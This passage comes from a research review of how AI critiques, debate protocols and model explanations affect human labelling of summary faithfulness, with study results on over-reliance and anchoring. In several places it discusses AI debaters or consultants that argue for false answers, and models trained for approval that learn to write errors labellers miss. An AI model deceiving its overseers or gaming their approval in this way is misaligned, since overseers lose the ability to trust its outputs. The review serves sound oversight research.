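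People also differ in how well they reject bad suggestions. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed existing error marks in translations, including false ones the researchers had planted. On average they removed most of the planted marks, but a minority of raters often left them in. With only three or four labellers per summary, as in StorySumm, one or two such people could decide many verdicts. Reviewing earlier marks did make two separate groups of raters agree more. The researchers had no answer key, so they took this increased agreement as a sign of higher quality.

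*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes the largest recent trial of model-written critiques, in which a model commented on more than 20,000 randomly chosen peer reviews at ICLR, an AI conference. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that 27% of reviewers updated their reviews. The updated reviews were 80 words longer, and assessors judged them more informative. This shows that many experts will act on a model's criticism when they are free to ignore it. However, the model was criticising the reviews, and nobody measured whether the reviewers' opinions of the papers became more correct.

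In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The authors warn that such critiques can anchor people's judgements, though a trial on a single paper can't show how strong the effect is. If the effect is common, high agreement among labellers who read the same critique is poor evidence that they are right. Majority voting would also be much less useful, because it corrects individual mistakes only when labellers don't all make the same one.

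## Showing labellers arguments on both sides

A critique presents one side, so if it is wrong, the labeller has to notice the error on their own. A model arguing the opposite side could point it out.

### Debate as a contest

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the proposal as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

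1. Two copies of a model take opposed answers to a question.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the transcript and picks the player who contributed the most true and useful statements.
4. Training rewards the winner, and the model improves by playing against itself.

The hope behind debate is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A lying debater has to keep the lie consistent with everything else in the transcript, while the opponent needs to find only one weak point. If that is right, honesty is the best strategy for both players. Leike and colleagues left open whether this holds for statements that are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are.

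In a debate over ChatGPT's summary of the valentine story, one debater might argue that the summary is unfaithful and quote the line about the single plate. The defender might reply that the narrator hasn't set the second place yet. If the first debater then quotes the lines in which the narrator puts her heart on the plate, the defender has nothing left in the story to quote. A labeller who found the defender's reply convincing can now see why it fails.

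StorySumm's debate-style protocol shows labellers arguments on both sides, but the two sides don't compete. GPT-4 wrote both arguments, there were no rebuttals, and there was no penalty for conceding, as GPT-4 did over Daniel's accident.

The protocol is also narrower than a debate over a whole summary. In such a debate, the critic chooses what to attack, so if it can produce only a trivial complaint, that is some evidence that the summary is faithful. StorySumm's labellers settled only one detail, which GPT-4 picked, and this gives no such evidence. The protocol scored below binary labelling on both answer keys, but that is weak evidence against debate as Irving and colleagues meant it.

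### Judges who could not read the story

The early experiments with people used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science fiction stories. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people who knew a passage argue for the right answer and for a wrong one, then showed the arguments to judges who had not read the whole passage. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

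Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates between skilled people. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The study compared debate with consultancy, where a single expert takes questions from the judge and argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

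Judges were less accurate with skilled human consultants than with weak AI consultants. They found human consultancies much harder than human debates, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying. One-sided help in general carries this risk, because as the helper gets better at arguing, its wrong arguments also get more convincing. Michael and colleagues caution that the AI consultants may have been poor liars partly because their developers had trained them to be honest.

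Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate, as one would expect if truth has the advantage in a debate.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, however, because the judge hears the right answer defended only half the time, rather than every time as in debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, make this point about their own results and add a harder comparison, with a judge who gets no help.

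### Why hidden text matters

If the judge can't read the story, every accurate quotation is new information, so debate can raise accuracy just by showing the judge the right passages. A summary labeller usually has the whole source, so a quotation can only draw attention to a line the labeller skimmed or misread. That is still useful, as the single plate shows, but the gain is likely to be smaller than in the hidden-text experiments.

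However, a labeller with the source can look up the context of a misleading quotation, which should make it easier to catch a dishonest debater.

Kenton and colleagues tested how much hidden text matters, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and equal or weaker language models were the judges. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, and the others hid nothing. Debate beat consultancy on every task. On the hidden-article tasks, debate also beat a judge who answered without the article, but not one who read it. On the other tasks, debate had at most a small advantage over asking the judge directly.

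A summary labeller has both the source and the arguments. Kenton and colleagues did not test that combination on the hidden-article tasks, but their results suggest that reading the source is hard to improve on.

In other versions, the model chose its own answer to defend. This is more like ordinary AI help, where nobody assigns the model a wrong answer. In consultancy, the judge found the model equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, the judge was much better at spotting wrong choices, though slightly worse at accepting right ones.

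Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that hiding text from the judge is a poor substitute for a real difference in ability. A judge who has all the facts may still decide wrongly because an argument is too sophisticated to follow. This matters less for summaries of short stories, because a careful reader can follow nearly all arguments about the plot.

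### A test with people and nothing hidden

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest.

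Participants first gave an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate conditions, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words, and answered again. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for one statement. The debaters had no hidden text, but participants were not allowed to look anything up.

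The table leaves out a condition in which the final question was about a different subtopic. The numbers of people who switched are reconstructed from the published percentages.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
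| Debate, later followed by a group chat | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later followed by a chat with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The main result, the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, is statistically significant even after correction for multiple tests. But that group happened to start well below 50%, so random guessing on the second answer would also have raised its accuracy. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%.

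The direction in which people switched answers is better evidence that the debates helped. Of the 23 switches, 19 went from wrong to right. If people had switched at random, about 13 or 14 would have, because 54 of the 92 participants started with the wrong answer.

The two groups that went on to a chat also read this kind of debate and answered again before chatting, so their answers provide a further check. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about ten points with a 95% interval of about 5 to 16. This gain is smaller than the headline figure but much better established.

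Consultancy did not make people more accurate, but with only 80 people the true effect could be anything from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 12. The evidence that debate helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats consultancy. Consultancy raised people's average confidence rating from 57 to 73, a larger increase than the rise from 58 to 68 after the debates in the 92-person group.

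Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of people who had read the same debate. They sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three afterwards, so the members of a group never met. By simple majority, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted in proportion to the voter's confidence, so that one person at 90 outvotes two at 40, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

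The improvement looks larger for groups partly because of how voting works. If three people are each right with probability p, independently, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 60% this is 65%, but with p = 45% it is only 43%. Voting therefore makes a group more accurate than its members when they are usually right and less accurate when they are usually wrong, so it exaggerates any change in their accuracy that crosses 50%. Weighting votes by confidence also added little. After the debate, it gave the right answer for 47 groups instead of 45.

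More confident answers were more often right. In a pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85, but only 28% of answers met that threshold. Discussing the answers afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in human group chats lasting three to ten minutes.

These results are encouraging for labelling, but participants had to decide which debater to believe without checking anything, while a summary labeller can go back to the story. The experiment shows that two-sided arguments can help people who lack the facts, but not that they add much for labellers who can read the story themselves.

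Carro and colleagues found mixed results when they used language models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. They suggest that strong judges already knew most of the answers and that weak ones couldn't evaluate the arguments. Experiments with model judges are therefore an unreliable guide to how people will respond to a debate.

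### When a critic helps, and how many turns it needs

Model judges are still useful for studying how debate works, because researchers can run thousands of trials and inspect the judge's reasoning. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge everything it needed to check an answer, much as a labeller has the source.

One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, running on the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer argued without a critic.

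Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Like balanced accuracy, macro-F1 penalises a judge who approves everything.

They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves instead of just summarising what the debaters wrote.

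| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself in consultancy | Judge checked for itself in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
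| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, although the gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from the judges approving a smaller share of the wrong answers, down 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right answers about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to work. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and both failed in the other two. Five pairings are too few to tell whether one condition would be enough, or whether both just reflect how capable the models are.

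The condition on the critic may help explain StorySumm's results. When Subbiah and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a direct verdict on all 96 summaries, its balanced accuracy was 57.8% against the expanded labels. The binary labellers scored 74.0% on the validation part. The figures cover different sets of summaries, but they suggest that GPT-4 was a worse judge than the people it was helping. It could still usefully suggest places to look, as in the hybrid protocol, because that doesn't require its verdicts to be right. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the same format might work better today.

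The later turns added almost nothing. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the opening statements, judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found that the number of turns had little effect. StorySumm's protocol lacked the rebuttals that define a debate, but these results suggest that adding them might not have improved it much. An independent critic that finds errors well probably matters more. Elasky and colleagues note that longer debates may still be useful for training models, but they did not test this.

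This also makes the distinction between debate and critique less clear. If the critic's opening statement alone provides nearly all the benefit, the labeller may need only the summary and a good critique of it. The OpenAI critic for topic summaries provided something close to that.

Allowing debaters to change sides may help more than giving them extra turns. Jiang and colleagues started with two models that had given different answers to an expert-level exam question, at least one of them right. The models looked for the particular premise or step they disagreed about, and after each exchange either could adopt the other's answer. Weaker models judging these discussions were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The method assumes both models are trying to find the right answer, so it offers no special protection against a dishonest one.

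When the two sides argue about a summary, the crux might be whether "a meal for her" means that she will eat it. A labeller can settle that more easily than whether the summary as a whole is faithful.

### Does the protocol favour the truth?

All these studies measure how often the judge is right. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that this is the wrong measure when the judge's verdicts will be used to train a model.

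Their counterexample is a protocol in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. The judge would be right just as often but would provide no oversight, because the judge would also believe a model that had learned to lie.

They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The agent score difference is

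ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after a model has argued for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If a judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. This judge believes the honest model more often, but still believes the lying one more than half the time. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is 0.

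Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their version of the measure had a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, modestly above the 1.24 for a judge with no help. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model, did much worse than no help, scoring 0.28 to 0.37.

With yes-or-no faithfulness labels, if a labeller approves 80% of faithful summaries and 60% of unfaithful ones, a model trained to win approval can raise its approval rate by 20 percentage points by being faithful. This gap always equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, so balanced accuracy, unlike plain accuracy, already measures how much the labels favour faithful summaries.

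A protocol's balanced accuracy on StorySumm measures the advantage it gives to faithful summaries only for the kind of errors in the test. Those errors were accidental, and the assistant models' output was not meant to mislead anyone. A model trained for approval may learn to write errors that labellers are more likely to miss, as happened in the RLHF experiments with time-limited judges. The StorySumm score could then overstate the protocol's advantage to faithful summaries during training.

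### Models that debate summaries without a labeller

*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies debate to summary faithfulness. In its system, MADISSE, language models replace the human labeller, arguing with each other and producing the verdict. The results therefore show how debate affects a model's judgement, not whether people would benefit from reading the arguments.

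The design starts from an observation about language models. When asked whether a summary is faithful, they miss many errors, but when told that it is unfaithful, they can often explain what is wrong. MADISSE exploits this by assigning starting positions:

1. Four copies of a model, Llama 3 in the main experiments, read the document and the summary. Two start from the position that the summary is faithful and two from the position that it is unfaithful, whatever the truth.
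2. Each copy gives a label and an explanation, reads the others' arguments, and may change its label. The debate lasts up to three rounds and stops early if all four agree.
3. If they still disagree, further copies of the model read the final arguments in different random orders and decide by majority vote.

A larger version runs three separate debates and counts the votes of all the debaters. The table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries.

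| Source of the summaries | One model, no debate | Debate without assigned positions | Debate with assigned positions | Three debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeetingBank (council meetings) | 68.2% | 69.1% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| MediaSum (interviews) | 56.2% | 63.1% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| CNN (news) | 60.2% | 60.3% | 66.9% | 69.1% |
| XSum (news) | 68.1% | 70.2% | 75.1% | 73.6% |

On three of the four datasets, debate without assigned positions was barely better than a single model. Most of the improvement came from assigning positions, probably because copies of the same model otherwise tend to agree from the start. StorySumm does something similar by requiring GPT-4 to identify a possible inconsistency.

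On MeetingBank, a single model missed 57% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 7% of faithful ones. One debate with assigned positions cut misses to about 27% but raised false alarms to 25%. Three debates gave a better balance, with 30% missed and 12% wrongly flagged.

The verdict also depended heavily on how many debaters started on each side. Koupaee and colleagues ran debates with five debaters on the same MediaSum documents and summaries, with different starting majorities. When three debaters started from "unfaithful", the system missed 37% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 23% of faithful ones. When three started from "faithful", it missed 72% and wrongly flagged 4%. A developer can adjust the starting split to trade missed errors against false alarms, but if the better argument usually won, we would expect the split to matter less.

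Carro and colleagues saw the same kind of conformity in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. During discussion, copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Minority copies changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, this pattern reversed.

Koupaee and colleagues also used the debates to look for summaries with no single right label. Much like Ding and colleagues, they call a summary ambiguous if different readings of it lead to different verdicts. One summary says that Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". It is faithful if read to mean that she spoke after Trump's comments and after Brexit, but not if read to mean that Trump commented on both subjects. Their 16 types of ambiguity also include unstated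 inferences. In one example, the source says that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary adds that they "jumped in".

Professional linguists checked 770 summary sentences from MeetingBank, and 131 (17%) had a final label of ambiguous. The share was far lower in Ding and colleagues' benchmark, which has a separate category for claims that need outside knowledge.

The researchers then compared ways of detecting the ambiguous sentences automatically:

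- Asking a model for a verdict 41 times and looking for a near-even split had a balanced accuracy of 52.0%, hardly better than chance.
- Giving a model the list of ambiguity types reached 59.3%.
- Treating a sentence as ambiguous if no debater had changed sides after three rounds reached 66.1%.
- Giving a model the list together with the debaters' arguments, and asking whether both sides had a sound case, reached 71.4%.

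The poor result for repeated questioning suggests that a model can give the same answer every time even when another reading is possible. Arguments for both sides make that other reading explicit. They could also help a labeller, who might otherwise reject "jumped in" without considering how else the parents could have reached the boy.

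## When help sways the labeller

A model's suggestion can also lead labellers to abandon a correct verdict. In StorySumm, for example, the hybrid labellers decided after seeing GPT-4's suggestion that Hope isn't a victim of Margaret's curse.

They had a reason, since Hope, who narrates the story, says of Margaret, "She cursed my father", which technically makes the father the target. But the sentence continues "with me as the vessel", and elsewhere Hope says Margaret cursed her too. A labeller who looks up the curse finds a line that seems to prove the objection, and may stop there. One line can be enough to confirm a real error, but the labeller may have to find a second line that overturns the first to reject a false one. GPT-4's arguments against each possible error, which the researchers left out of the hybrid list, might have helped the labeller find that second line.

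Subbiah and colleagues concluded that labellers were "highly influenced by the model suggestions". How much harm this did depends on what labellers would have decided alone, and StorySumm has little evidence on that. The binary labellers judged only one of the 15 faithful summaries that the hybrid labellers wrongly flagged.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A labeller over-relies on the assistant model by following it when it is wrong, and under-relies by failing to use it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses much the same definitions. They leave a difficulty, because a labeller who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) deals with this by starting from the person's first decision, made before seeing the advice:

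| First verdict | Advice | Labeller keeps the first verdict | Labeller switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

If the first verdict and the advice agree, the final verdict doesn't reveal whether the person relied on the model.

Many experiments collect no first verdict. Researchers can still compare people who had help with people who didn't, separately for the cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. Average accuracy with help is

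cR + (1 − c)W

where c is the share of cases in which the model is right, R is people's accuracy in those cases, and W is their accuracy in the rest.

Suppose the assistant model judges 80 of 100 summaries correctly. Unaided labellers judge 60% correctly, whether or not the model is right, so they get 60 right. With the model's help, they get 85% of the 80 right and 30% of the other 20, which makes 68 + 6 = 74. Their overall accuracy rises by 14 points, but they would have got 80 right by copying the model without reading anything. On the 20 summaries that the model got wrong, the number they judge correctly falls from 12 to six, and those are the only summaries on which a person can improve on the model.

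### Fact-checking with GPT-3.5

A real experiment gave results much like this example. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people wrote using Wikipedia to fool other people. The participants were in five groups of 16, and each group had different help.

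One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. A third saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5 generated from the same paragraphs, including a judgement of whether the claim was true. The fourth saw two explanations by GPT-3.5, one supporting the claim and one refuting it. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

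Single explanations from GPT-3.5, now a very old model, had the right verdict 78% of the time with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 59.5% without them. The table shows people's accuracy when the single explanation was right and when it was wrong, including for groups that didn't see it.

| Help | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
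| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Supporting and refuting explanations | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

The last two overall figures are calculated from the split, using c = 78%. The same calculation gives results within two points of the published figures for the other three groups.

On average, an explanation appears to help people as much as the passages do, and people needed only 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation, compared with 2.5 with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those with no help at all. They often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. People who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself.

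People also under-relied on the explanations, rejecting 13% of the correct ones, most often because of personal knowledge or a guess. One participant remembered a tour of Alcatraz and judged a false claim about its music room to be true. For every 100 claims, people corrected about eight of GPT-3.5's mistakes and overturned about ten of its correct answers, so they ended up slightly less accurate than the model alone.

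Whether people are more accurate on average with explanations than with passages depends on how often the model is right. With explanations, they were 8 points more accurate when the model was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations give higher average accuracy if the model is right more than 19/(8 + 19), or about 70%, of the time. A more accurate model would make explanations look better on average, even if people were no better at catching its mistakes.

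### Why two explanations didn't beat the passages

Showing both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims where the single explanation was wrong. People had no single verdict to copy, and the wrong side often contained a factual error or bad reasoning that the other side exposed. Sometimes both sides reached the same answer because GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the one it was assigned. This also happened in StorySumm's sample arguments about Daniel.

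But where the single explanation was right, showing people both sides lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The supporting explanation repeated that he was third, while the refuting one correctly said he was fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and a reader who couldn't see Wikipedia had little except tone to judge them by. The most common reason people gave for their choices was that one side was more convincing (42%).

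People given passages could look for the ranking themselves. They did about as well as people given paired explanations when the single explanation was wrong (54% against 56%) and somewhat better when it was right (79% against 73%), though neither difference was statistically significant. Paired explanations reduced over-reliance by making people choose between two sides, but didn't give them a better way to tell which side was right.

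Faithfulness labellers have the source, so they most resemble the group that saw both the passages and an explanation. When the explanation was added to the passages, accuracy rose from 79% to 87% if the explanation was right and fell from 54% to 43% if it was wrong. Each group had 16 people, so either change could be due to chance. Still, the results give no reason to think that having the source protects labellers from a wrong explanation.

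### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 308 people each received eight yes-or-no questions, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Each person saw every combination of correctness, explanation and sources once, and the researchers randomised which question went with which combination.

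| What came with Theta's answer | Accuracy, answer right | Accuracy, answer wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations again raised average accuracy but made people worse at rejecting Theta's wrong answers. They also made people more confident, whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, and gave the best accuracy when Theta was wrong.

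The very low scores against wrong answers overstate over-reliance. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly without help, so Theta's wrong answers were often what people already believed. Participants agreed with a bare wrong answer more often than with a bare right one (78.2% against 67.2%). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that agreement is only an approximate measure of reliance. Differences between rows are better evidence because every row used the same questions.

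Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may have helped less than this difference suggests. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which a model's citations may not be. For summaries, the equivalent would be to print the relevant line of the story beside each suggested error, so that labellers don't have to click.

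Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at only about half. People were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, and 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers hadn't planted these contradictions, so the three questions may also have been easier in other ways. If the effect is real, people could find it harder to spot errors by models that write more coherently.

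### Does an explanation create false trust?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examines which kinds of explanation mislead people who can't check an answer themselves. The participants were high school graduates, in five groups of 25. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

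One group saw only the answer. Other groups also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument written afterwards for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
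| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

Seeing the argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, which fits the results of Si and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides.

Palod and colleagues draw two conclusions that their figures don't support. They conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but false trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group with no explanation. They also describe two-sided arguments as the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Judged by the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, full reasoning did just as well, and the other two formats also beat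 no explanation.

Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. The 7-point drop in accepted wrong answers with two-sided arguments has a margin of error of about 14 points, and even the largest gain in the last column could be due to chance. The experiment therefore only weakly supports two-sided help, though its result is in the same direction as the larger effect Si and colleagues found.

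People's opinions of the help were a poor guide to its value. When they said the full reasoning helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it didn't help, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A team that chooses a labelling protocol by asking labellers what they found helpful could choose the most persuasive one.

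### Agreement without accuracy

If several labellers see the same suggestion and follow it, they will agree more often, whether or not the suggestion is right. Suppose half the summaries are faithful and each labeller, working alone, is right on 70% of the faithful summaries and 70% of the unfaithful ones. If their mistakes are independent, two labellers agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of summaries, and kappa is 0.16.

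Now give them all the same assistant model, which is also right 70% of the time. Each labeller copies it on a random 60% of summaries and judges the rest alone:

- When the model is right, each labeller is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, and two of them agree 79% of the time.
- When the model is wrong, each labeller is right with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and two of them agree 60% of the time.

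Overall agreement rises to 73% and kappa to 0.46, but each labeller is still right 70% of the time. The accuracy of a majority vote among three labellers falls from 78% to 73% because they now tend to make the same mistakes.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a similar rise in agreement among real labellers. Their 410 participants tagged quotes from community conversations, mostly with themes such as the reasons people gave for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Majorities chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 would have suggested when labellers had no help, and 81–87% when labellers saw the suggestions. All five labellers chose the suggested theme 8% of the time without help, and 38% of the time when the interface highlighted it in advance.

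The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Labellers applied "Basing decisions on data" to four of 200 quotes without help and to 19 with GPT-4's list. They were more confident with suggestions but no faster.

Many of these themes are matters of interpretation, and Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so the assisted labels could have been better or worse than the unaided ones. But a researcher who treated the assisted labels as the truth would have concluded that GPT-4 was good at the task. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced.

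GPT-4's suggestions also helped build StorySumm's expanded reference labels, but its scores show no sign of the same inflation. GPT-4's direct verdicts on the summaries had a balanced accuracy of 63.0% against the first reference labels and 57.8% against the expanded ones. The authors' check of the hybrid errors may have helped prevent inflation, since it removed false suggestions that labellers had accepted. These verdicts were also much more lenient than GPT-4's lists of suggested errors, so the expanded labels had little in common with the verdicts.

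### Asking for a verdict before showing the help

The obvious remedy is to have labellers commit to an answer before they see the model's. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt*, a study at the language-learning company Duolingo. Labellers judged what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as age or diet, without seeing the model's labels. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where labeller and model disagreed. If a case was still unclear, the labeller's original answer stood. The team didn't compare this procedure with showing the model's labels from the start. GPT-4o had also helped to draft the labelling guidelines, so the model could still influence the labels through them.

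Better evidence on timing comes from medicine. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that people scoring events in sleep recordings counted them more accurately, with much less undercounting, when the AI's help came as a final check than when they had it from the start. Overall, timing did not significantly affect how well they identified individual events. Participants mostly preferred to have the help from the start.

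People who answer before seeing the model's answer can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate from an image, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. For the same first estimate, an AI estimate 10 points higher was associated with a final estimate about 4.4 points higher. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this improved their answer. In the debate experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, everyone also answered first, and a one-sided argument still moved 18 of 80 people from a right answer to a wrong one.

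People are less likely to change a first answer when they are sure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching, even after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI were right. Confident labellers may therefore keep a mistaken verdict as well as a correct one. For example, a labeller who is sure that the valentine's dinner was for two may not look again when the model points out the single plate.

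Even so, a first verdict is worth collecting because it lets researchers measure over-reliance. If StorySumm's hybrid labellers had judged each summary before opening GPT-4's list, the researchers could have counted how many correct verdicts the labellers abandoned after seeing the list and how many mistakes they corrected. They would also have had unaided verdicts from the same people on all 96 summaries, with only one extra question.

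### Incentives, warnings and effort

Paying for accuracy seems to do little. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of company emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some wrong. Half the participants could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. Starting with three wrong figures in a row also made no meaningful difference, though it might have been expected to make people more careful.

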